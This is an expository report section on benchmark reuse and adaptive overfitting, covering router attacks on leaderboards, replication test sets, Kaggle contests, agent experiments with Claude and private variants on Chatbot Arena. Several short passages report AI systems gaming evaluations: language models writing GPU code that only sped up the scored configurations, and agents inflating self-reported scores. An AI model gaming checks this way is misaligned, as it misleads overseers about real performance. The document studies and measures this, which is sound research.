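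### An attack with routers

The reduction uses artificial models, so Allouah and Duchi also tested an attack on stored results from four real benchmarks. This attack resembles the majority-vote attack but uses routers instead of random guesses. A router is a program that sends each prompt to one of several models.

They split each benchmark's items into three parts: one for planning the attack, one that plays the role of the reused evaluation set, and one held out to check the result. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

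1. Use the planning items to choose two good models that tend to fail on different prompts.
2. Create thousands of routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of the two models at random.
3. Submit them all and note the feedback.
4. Keep the routers that the feedback shows to be promising.
5. Submit a final router that follows the majority of the kept routers on each prompt.

Only the last submission is adaptive. Each router's score can be calculated from the stored results of the two models, so the attacker never has to run a model.

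Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's average only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Both kinds of feedback reveal less than most real leaderboards, which show every model's scores.

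In the table, the score gap is the largest difference at any point between the published best average and the best average on the held-out items. The figures are 90th percentiles over 250 random splits. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Submissions | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, single score (points) | False winners, Pareto (%) | False winners, single score (%) |
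|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2 | 56.0 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 76.0 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Average | | | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2 | 48.5 |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items. With Pareto feedback on HELM Capabilities, the final router's average rank was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

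The difference between the two kinds of feedback is clearest on HELM Lite, which has the most criteria. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw the scores of about 13,000 of the random routers in an average trial. With single-score feedback, it saw the scores of only two routers across all 250 trials, so in nearly every trial it had nothing to combine. This happened because a random mixture of two models almost never beat the best real model's average.

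The Pareto attacker needs the scores of both underlying models to judge which routers are promising. On each of the four benchmarks, the share of trials in which the feedback revealed these scores equals the false-winner rate, so the attack apparently succeeded whenever the attacker had the scores.

Single-score feedback also produced false winners in nearly half the trials. But unlike the Ladder, this leaderboard displayed every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required a lead of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with a single score but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback, where a router needed that lead under just one weighting. Much larger thresholds reduced false winners further but also hid real improvements, which made the published scores less accurate.

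These results show that the attack can work on real benchmark data, but the attacker acts deliberately and makes far more submissions than most organisers would accept. The test also used one frozen version of LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions.

### Allowing fewer comparisons

Organisers can lower the capacity by restricting the weightings. If a leaderboard shows only the best score so far on each criterion, users can compare models on only one criterion at a time. With d criteria and a margin of γ, the capacity is then 1 + d·⌊1/γ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For five criteria and a margin of 2 points, it is 251, compared with 51 for a single ranking. The √k rate would apply only once the number of criteria grew in proportion to k, instead of log k.

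The drawback is that some users can no longer compare models on the mix of tasks that matters to them. Averaging everything into one ranking limits these comparisons further, and the ranking can also be unstable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that the more model rankings differ across a benchmark's tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes, such as adding random labels to some tasks, reorder the combined ranking.

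### How often this happens in ordinary development

These results weaken Blum and Hardt's explanation of why reuse sometimes does little harm, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness arises in ordinary model development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and then test whether the gains hold on fresh items.

The risk of overfitting to several criteria depends largely on how many different ways real models can come out best. The proofs allow any combination of scores, but a model that is good at one task is usually good at others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across 16 AI systems, a single underlying factor explains 67.1% of the variation in scores on whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% of the variation on individual tasks. The sample is small, and shared variation does not measure frontier capacity. Still,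 the figures suggest that a few broad category scores may give developers less to exploit than the number of categories implies, and that task-by-task results may give them much more to exploit than category scores do.

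## How much overfitting repeated testing has produced

The attacks described so far can add tens of points to a score, but they are deliberate. To measure how much ordinary work on models inflates scores, researchers need test items that were not used during development. They have mostly found little inflation, using new test sets built to match old ones, contests that kept part of their data hidden, and controlled experiments.

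### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues built new versions of both test sets by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the collection its creators had used, and two graduate students on the team labelled them, as students had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given object. They then chose ten photographs per class, matching the new test set to the original by how often workers had picked the photographs.

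Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set (%) | New test set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
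| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

These drops are too large to be chance, since the 95% margin on 10,000 photographs is at most one point. Adaptive overfitting may seem the obvious explanation, but it predicts a different pattern. The later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so they should have lost more accuracy than the earlier ones. In fact they tended to lose less. Straight lines fit the results well:

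new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7% on CIFAR-10,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2% on ImageNet.

Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. If researchers had made progress only on the old items, each point would have come with less than one point on the new set. The order of the models also hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell to third but finished within a tenth of a point of the new leader.

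Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To check how much the choice of images matters, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool, using photographs that workers had picked more often. All three sets were correctly labeled, but compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on the next, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most frequently picked photographs.

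Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet accuracy drop to a bias in how the new photographs were matched to the original ones. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some photographs seemed clearer than they were by chance, just as a model can score well on a test by luck. After they remeasured how often workers selected each photograph and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

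The slopes are good evidence against large and growing overfitting, but a small amount would barely change them. Suppose overfitting had inflated the best CIFAR-10 model's old score by half a point and the random-features model's not at all. Without that inflation, the slope between the two would have been 1.82 instead of 1.75. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that overfitting might have lowered every model's new score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. On ImageNet, the unexplained 3.6 points are a rough upper limit on such an effect, unless other differences made the new photographs easier.

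### One hundred and twenty Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests usually split one test set at random into public and private items, so the difference between a submission's public and private scores estimates overfitting without the need to match new data to old. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

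They studied the 34 contests scored by accuracy in most detail. In all but one, a line fitted to all the submissions ran close to the line of equal public and private scores. For most contests, the average difference between the two scores was within 2 percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive.

Overfitting should be easiest to see among the submissions with the highest public scores, where the winner's curse also adds to the gap. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% of submissions in the four contests with the most entries. Two contests showed little sign of a gap, and the other two had gaps of about a point in opposite directions. One of these last two was a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items. With that many scores on a yes-or-no test of the same size, the majority-vote attack could raise the score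 of random guesses to about 99%. Yet the contest's top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

In the other contest, which asked entrants to predict insurance purchases, the top submissions scored about one percentage point lower on the private items. The two parts of the test had 59,657 and 139,199 items, so the standard error of the difference for a fixed model is only about a quarter of a point. Selection probably caused at least some of the gap, though scores were around 55% and a point made little practical difference.

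Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce gaps as large as the ones they found. In most comparisons for these four contests, large gaps were more common than chance predicted. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, but the calculation treats submissions as independent. Many were probably similar models, so a chance gap in one would tend to appear in the others. With hundreds of thousands of items, the calculation also detects differences too small to matter.

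Five contests had much larger average gaps. According to Roelofs and colleagues, the one with the largest gap had not divided its items at random. Another used brain recordings from only seven people and did not mix them randomly between the public and private parts. The other three had very few items in at least one part. One had 90 public items, one had 100 private items, and one had 209 of each. Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They may be right, but adaptive overfitting should also be largest on small test sets, so leaving out the small contests makes the results less informative about small benchmarks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test items.

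The other 86 contests used different measures, such as log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Their results were similar, but the available data were not enough to calculate error bars.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In contests, researchers can only observe what entrants happened to do. Fregonara and colleagues instead ran an experiment in which the only difference was the data used to choose the model. They tuned hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers fix before training. Each run had three steps:

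1. Draw a training set at random, with replacement, and divide the unused items equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 configurations of hyperparameters at random and train a model with each.
3. Choose one model by its validation score and one by its test score, and take the gap between their test scores.

They did this 30 times for each of eight model designs on five tasks, training 36,000 models in all. The tasks were MNIST-1D (a simplified version of digit recognition), CIFAR-10, and three language tasks (RTE, MRPC and CoLA). The table averages the gaps over the eight designs. The table's last column shows how much the test score of the validation-chosen model typically varied from run to run.

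| Task | Test items | Runs with no gap (%) | Average gap (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41 | 1.13 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| RTE | 509 | 26 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| MRPC | 750 | 13 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

In at least 90% of the runs with no gap, both rules chose the same configuration. In the rest, they chose different configurations that tied.

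Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant effect for all 40 combinations of design and task. The size of the effect is more informative than its significance, because the model with the best test score can never score below the comparison model on the test set. The gap between the two was smaller than the run-to-run variation for 35 of the 40 combinations, and the largest gap was 2.8 points, for DistilBERT on RTE.

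To check whether the test-tuned models were really better, Fregonara and colleagues ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on Recht and colleagues' new test set. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% accuracy and the test-tuned models 86.12%. The test-tuned models' small advantage on the original test set had disappeared, as one would expect if it was only luck.

Tuning every model on the test set barely changed the rankings. The order stayed the same on three tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapped places. But this holds only if every model is tuned in the same way. On MRPC, the best model scored 86.2% when tuned on validation data, and the second-best scored 86.0%. If only the second-best model had been tuned on the test set, it would have scored 87.1% and ranked first.

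Fregonara and colleagues call the gap adaptive overfitting, but their random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose new configurations. In this report's terms, they measured the winner's curse from one round of selection. For 30 equally good models with independent errors, the winner's curse formula predicts an excess of about 4.2 points on RTE, more than twice the measured average. A search that used earlier scores might produce a larger gap, which they list as a limitation. They also repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D design, again with random search, using 100 configurations per run and 10,000 test items, and the results were much the same.

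### When tuning picks a worse model

An inflated score does little harm if it still leads developers to the best model. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often it leads them to a worse one. During a search, the current leader is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning occurs when the final leader has a higher test error than an earlier leader. They express its severity as

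relative overtuning = (final error − lowest error) / (starting error − lowest error),

where all errors are on test data and the lowest error is the best achieved by any leader. Suppose a search starts at 20% error, reaches 15%, and then switches to a configuration that looks better on the validation data but has 16% error. It has lost one of the five points it had gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a worse model than it started with.

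Schneider and colleagues calculated this for tuning runs from seven earlier studies. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which test performance hardly improved, because the formula would divide by a number close to zero for them. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% had a value below 0.1, and 10% had a value above 1. The excluded runs include searches where no leader ever beat the starting configuration on test data, so some of those may also have ended with a model worse than the starting one.

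Overtuning varied widely between studies. One had almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in over 15%. In one of those two, Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations each. Using 5,000 data items instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

This study also included Bayesian optimisation, which is adaptive because it uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Compared with random search, it made overtuning slightly more frequent but less severe. Schneider and colleagues also cite Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), who found that Bayesian optimisation produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search, but also slightly better test scores.

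### Conditions these studies leave out

The controlled studies cover single searches with at most a few hundred configurations. Fregonara and colleagues point out that overfitting on a public benchmark can build up over years as many groups reuse it. The new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets cover this long-term reuse, but only for image classification. All the Kaggle contests were classification tasks too, and Roelofs and colleagues leave open whether there is more overfitting in regression, where models predict a quantity. Most of the studies also select on a single score, although the router attack showed that feedback on several criteria can make overfitting easier.

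The results also depend on developers trying to build a model that works. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents access to the validation data and told them to put maximising the validation score above everything else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on held-out data. The agents could read the validation items, so their overfitting did not come only from repeated scoring.

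AI systems can also overfit without such instructions. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them faster. Software returned detailed results for a few configurations, such as particular input sizes, and kept each version that beat the best so far. Of 53 final programs that gained at least 5% in speed on those configurations, 16 did not keep their gain on a configuration the search had never measured. One ran about eight times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 10% slower on the new one, because the model had written faster code that handled only the case it was scored on.

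This failure rate is not directly comparable with the small gaps on Kaggle, because the new configurations differed in kind from the measured ones and the rate therefore reflects both overfitting and a change in the data. In two of the 16 cases, the original program was already close to the chip's limit on the new configuration, leaving little room for improvement. Still, nobody had told the models to cheat, and their instructions required programs that worked for any configuration.

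### Language-model benchmarks

Researchers have also written new questions to check language-model benchmarks, but lower scores on them can come from contamination as well as adaptive overfitting. A limited search found no replication from 2025 or 2026 that separates the two causes.

*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes new questions made to match one category of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The new questions passed four tests for being indistinguishable from the old ones, so a change in the questions is a less likely explanation for any difference in scores. But comparing 20 models' scores on the old and new questions still gives only the combined effect of contamination and selection.

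In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) say that choosing checkpoints by benchmark score is a separate source of inflated scores. They wrote 161 new programming problems, and leading models did up to 43% worse on these than on the older benchmark HumanEval. However, they chose problems that a strong model could not solve, so the drop doesn't measure how much HumanEval scores are inflated.

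Two more recent experiments isolate contamination, without using repeated scores to choose a model. In *CoEval* (2026), a small model trained to memorise 200 science questions scored 100% on them and 74% on fresh ones. Without this training, the same model had scored 62.5% and 53%. The gap grew from about 10 points to 26, so memorisation accounts for about 16 points of it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar experiment with small models and a set of mathematics problems.

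Regularly replacing a benchmark does not separate the two causes either, because a new edition removes memorised questions and the effects of past selection together. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds each new edition of its benchmark from six months of recent research papers, using the same procedure each time. Researchers sometimes describe both causes as contamination. Bean and colleagues, for example, write that selecting methods by their benchmark results can end up "effectively contaminating the benchmark".

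To separate the effects of selection and contamination, organisers could copy Kaggle's design by dividing a secret set of questions at random and publishing scores on only one part. Selection could then inflate the published scores, but contamination could not affect either part as long as developers never obtained any of the questions. The organisers would have to run the models themselves because, as Matton and colleagues point out, questions sent to a company's model can end up in its later training data.

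## Why ordinary reuse often does little harm

Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, whose usual test set has 50,000 images. At that scale, the worst-case error rate of √(k/n) guarantees nothing, yet the replication data show little adaptive overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggested that this is because researchers respond only to clear improvements. Other proposed explanations are that the models are similar, that there are many possible answers, that researchers have limited memory, and that the winning methods are simple.

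### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. They define the similarity of two models as the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, their similarity would be

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂),

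which averages 0.62 over all the pairs. The actual average was 0.85. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

The union bound is too pessimistic when models are similar. It adds up every model's chance of a misleading score, as if no two scores could be misleading at once, but an easy draw of images raises the scores of similar models together. For two equally good models with similarity η, the standard error of the difference between their scores on n items is √((1 − η)/n). On 1,000 questions, that is 1.9 points at a similarity of 0.62 and 1.2 points at 0.85. In the winner's curse formula, a similarity of 0.85 between these models corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.6, which lowers the expected excess by more than a third.

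The formal guarantee improves much less. For a margin of one point on 50,000 images, the ordinary union bound covers about 257,000 models fixed in advance, and Mania and colleagues raise this number about fourfold. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so the same gain would narrow the margin for a given number of models by only about 5%. They get a limit of about 100 million models by assuming that every model gets a set of easy images right and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues accept that it is not exactly true, but expect the remaining dependence between models to help further.

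For adaptive models, Mania and colleagues prove that similarity could reduce the error from √(k/n) to about the rate that noisy answers achieve. This requires a small set of representative models to approximate every model that the scores could have led to. Nobody can check this directly because most of those models were never built. For indirect evidence, they ran an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, which used earlier results to choose later designs. Twenty designs drawn at random from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%, compared with the similarity of about 93.8% expected if their mistakes were independent.

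Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Unlike the majority-vote attack, this vote did not use test scores, but it illustrates how little one can gain by combining models that make the same mistakes.

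### Tests with many possible answers

On a yes-or-no test, an analyst can turn a bad set of guesses into a good one by reversing it. With 1,000 possible answers, knowing that one is wrong still leaves 999. Feldman and colleagues prove that, on a test with n items and m equally likely answers, an analyst who starts with no knowledge of the answers can gain at most about

max( √(k/(mn)), k/n )

from k queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. While the first term is larger, the same gain takes about m times as many queries as it would without the factor m.

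Their own efficient attack needed a number of queries proportional to m², which left open whether many classes protect a test even better than this bound suggests. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) showed that they do not, by giving an attack that needs a number of queries proportional only to m. The attack gives the same answer to every item in a block. In the simplest version, the analyst submits "class 1" for every item, keeps that answer if the score is at least 1/m, and otherwise switches to "class 2" for every item. With more queries, the analyst does much the same for each block.

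ImageNet's 1,000 classes do protect it, but much less than their number suggests. The first term is larger only up to about 50 queries, and after 5,000 queries the formula gives about 10 points, compared with 22 for a yes-or-no test of the same size.

The protection from having many possible answers also weakens if the analyst already has a good model. Feldman and colleagues attacked the ImageNet test set using the predictions of a standard network with 75.1% accuracy. After 5,200 queries, the attack gained 0.42 points when it used the network's predictions only as a starting estimate. It gained 1.44 points when it concentrated on the 10,000 images where the network was least confident, and 3.0 points when it also considered only the network's two most likely labels for each image. The last version in effect turns ImageNet into a test with two options per image. The router attack does the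 same for language models, because a router choosing between two models has only two options for each prompt, however many answers are possible.

### Analysts who forget

The worst-case proofs let an analyst make full use of every earlier answer. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider analysts with a more limited memory. They represent what an analyst knows as a state h, which changes with each answer a:

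h_t = ψ_t(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

Suppose an analyst's next query depends only on an internal state that each answer updates. A "progressive" analyst gives more weight to recent answers, so any difference between two earlier states is multiplied by at most λ at every step, where λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.5, the influence of an old answer falls to about a thousandth after ten more queries. If λ is 0.99, that takes about 690 queries. A "conservative" analyst relies on the first answers and reacts less and less to new ones, like a training program that takes smaller and smaller steps. If the influence of old answers on a progressive analyst, or of new answers on a conservative one, shrinks at a fixed rate, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. The result for conservative analysts also requires noise in the answers.

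These results depend on small influences disappearing completely, so Zrnic and Hardt assume that the analyst's state is rounded, as numbers in a computer are. Without rounding, an analyst of either kind can overfit as much as one with a perfect memory. Limiting the analyst to the last few queries and answers doesn't prevent this either, because the analyst can store older results in the queries themselves. Development teams do something similar without intending to, because their training recipes keep the settings that won earlier comparisons even if nobody remembers the scores.

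Arora and Zhang call the idea interesting but apparently untestable, and add that it doesn't help anyone avoid or detect overfitting.

### Methods that fit in a short description

Arora and Zhang's explanation uses the counting argument behind the Ladder. At most 2^b models have a description of exactly b bits, so a union bound can cover them all if b is small. Listing a neural network's parameters would take far too many bits, so they count the bits in the recipe for training it.

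The length of a recipe depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything that had been discovered when the test set was created, but nothing since. They call their method Rip van Winkle's razor, after the story of a man who sleeps for twenty years. The referee's knowledge cannot depend on the test set, so relying on it adds nothing to the recipe's length. For ImageNet, the instruction "Train with momentum 0.9" needs no explanation because momentum is older than the test set. Batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on such test sets. The recipe therefore has to include its formula, which takes about 100 bits.

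With probability at least 1 − δ,

population error ≤ test error + √( 2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (b + log₂(C/δ)) / n ).

Here C is the maximum length of a description, which Arora and Zhang set at 5,000 bits, and p equals the whole right-hand side and is found by solving the equation. The network ResNet-152 has a test error of 4.49% on 50,000 images, counting an answer as right if the correct label is among its first five guesses. Their shortest estimate of its recipe is 426 bits, which adds 2.9 points and limits the population error to 7.4%. Their longest is 1,032 bits, which raises the limit to 9.5%. The 426-bit estimate assumes that the referee knows the methods of AlexNet, an earlier network whose developers may have designed it without using this test set.

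Limiting the possible error to 3 to 5 points is informative for a test set this heavily used, but the argument gives much weaker limits for small tests. With 1,000 questions, a 426-bit recipe gives a Hoeffding margin of about 39 points, and a 5-point margin would require a recipe of fewer than two bits.

The recipe must also work for most random starting values of the network's parameters. If a team publishes the luckiest of many training runs, the bound doesn't cover that run's score unless the recipe also specifies the run, which takes more bits.

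### Testing the idea with AI research agents

AI agents make it possible to carry out this thought experiment, because a new agent knows nothing about an earlier agent's work except what its instructions contain. Bertran and colleagues used instances of Anthropic's model Claude Opus in three roles:

1. An explorer edits training code, trains a model and receives its score on a hidden validation set, for up to several hundred rounds.
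2. Whenever a model sets a new best score, a compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the method in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A reproducer builds a model from the description and the training data. It gets no validation data, scores or code from the explorer, and may not tune the result.

They did this for eight datasets. The tasks were predicting incomes from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, generating images, modelling text, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. On all eight, the explorer's validation scores stayed close to its scores on a holdout it never saw.

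A reproduction counted as a success if its validation score was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's. With 32 tokens, reproducers succeeded for 38 of the 41 record-setting models. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. For one text model with about 30 non-standard settings, performance held up with 16 tokens but fell sharply with eight.

The 5% criterion is lenient on easy tasks. With an empty description, reproducers scored about 79% on the census task and 91% on the sentiment task, while explorers reached about 82% and 94% in the one-bit experiment below. A description could therefore contain nothing useful and still pass. The gene-expression task provides more convincing evidence. Reproducers scored about 62% with an empty description and explorers reached about 75%, yet all four reproductions succeeded.

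In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues replaced the explorers' scores with feedback from the one-bit version of the Ladder described earlier. On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on the holdout as explorers that received exact scores, or slightly better. The exact scores apparently contributed little to the search.

### What the stress test detected

If short descriptions explain why the models did well on new data, overfitted models should be hard to reproduce from them. Bertran and colleagues checked this with the explorers mentioned earlier, which could read the validation items. These explorers also had smaller validation sets on five tasks, and the researchers added wrong labels on two of those. Of the explorers' 102 record-setting models, 38 overfitted by more than 10%. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions fell more than 5% short of the explorer on all 38. They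 also fell that far short on 6 of the other 64, so the check wrongly flagged about 9% of the models that had not overfitted.

That false-alarm rate matters more when overfitting is rare. If only 5% of the models had overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, nearly two-thirds of the flagged models would be false alarms.

The explorers overfitted by training on the validation items, which is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting from scores. A reproducer without those items can't train on them, so the test is good at detecting large gains of this kind. A gain of one or two points from repeated scoring would usually be too small to cross the 5% threshold. Several conditions also changed at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

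### What the agent experiments prove

The formal guarantees cover less than the experimental results. In the one-bit experiment, counting improvements gives 95% confidence intervals for the explorer's own models on the five classification tasks. The intervals extend 0.6 to 2.5 points either way. Validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, and the differences fell within these intervals.

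The guarantee for short descriptions covers only the reproducer's model, and it is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description gives a margin of about 20 points on 5,000 items. A match between the reproducer and the explorer is evidence that the explorer's method was simple, but it doesn't prove that the explorer's score was accurate.

Both guarantees also hold only if information about the validation set reaches the model solely through the tokens or bits that Bertran and colleagues counted. This condition could fail if Claude memorised some items from the public datasets during its own training. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, because explorers improved over many rounds and reproducers did worse with very short descriptions. They also banned the use of pretrained networks for tasks such as ImageNet, where the networks' training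 data might overlap with the validation set. The synthetic gene-expression data are also reassuring, since Claude could hardly have memorised them, but Bertran and colleagues accept that only newly collected data would address the concern directly.

Unlike the sleeping referee, Claude also has knowledge of methods that researchers developed over years of testing on these benchmarks. One description for CIFAR-10 just says "BatchNorm", a term the referee would not understand. The experiments therefore measure how much an agent's own search depends on the validation set, but not how much the field's shared knowledge already depends on these benchmarks.

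### Large searches, strong incentives and access to items

Large automated searches strengthen some of these explanations and weaken others. Models from one search are often near copies of each other, which helps limit overfitting. Forgetting becomes less plausible because software can keep every result, and Bertran and colleagues told their explorers to log each score and write down their reasoning. A winning method may also take many more bits to describe if the search chooses among random seeds or adjusts the weights of a large ensemble.

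*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a larger problem on MLE-bench, where AI agents enter 75 former Kaggle contests. In earlier experiments that it cites, choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is probably luck on the test data, so better validation could not recover all of it. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to long searches that reuse the same validation data, and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores. Bertran and colleagues' explorers searched for hundreds of rounds without a large gap, but separate software calculated their scores.

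Strong incentives to win undermine the explanations that rely on people's habits. A determined team can record every score, concentrate on the items it is unsure about, and combine models that fail on different items. The description-length bound holds whatever the team's motives, but only if the winning recipe is short.

Access to individual items does the most damage. A list showing which of 1,000 questions a model got right can carry 1,000 bits, while its score can carry only about ten. A team that can also read the correct answers can train on them, and then the number of possible answers per question makes no difference. Rebuilding the model from a short recipe, without the test items, is still a useful check, because gains that depend on those items should disappear.

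## Private model variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the website that ranks language models by people's votes, lets companies test unreleased models privately. A company can submit several variants and release only the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies were using this to inflate their rankings. The site's operators replied that the effect was small and that new votes would remove it. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as inflation, because the variant with the highest score may have been lucky or may really be better.

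### How the Arena scores a model

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site calls each comparison a battle. According to Arena, the company that runs the site and was called LMArena in 2025, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

A model's plain win rate would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each competitor i a strength θ_i and assumes

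P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j).

A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two battles out of three. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, so it can rank two models that have never met if they have faced some of the same opponents. It then converts each strength to a score:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) · ln θ.

A model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of winning a battle between them. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4%. Companies often call the score an Elo rating, after the chess rating system that the site used at first.

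A model's population score on the Arena is the score it would get from unlimited votes by the same mix of visitors. The Arena tests each variant on newly written prompts with new votes, so the majority-vote attack, which needs a fixed set of hidden answers, does not work there. A company that tests many variants can still benefit from the winner's curse, because it sees all the scores and chooses which model to release.

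### Who tested in private

Singh and colleagues combined several sources of data from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the data came from records LMArena had published, but those leave out battles with private variants. To find the private variants, the researchers wrote a script that visited the site regularly from January to March 2025 and collected about 5,800 battles, plus about 500 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

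The script asked the models who they were and who had trained them. This should not have affected the rankings, because LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. As a further precaution, the script then asked a very easy question, such as the capital of England, to make a tie likely.

| Company | Private variants on the main leaderboard | Additional variants on the vision leaderboard |
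|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |

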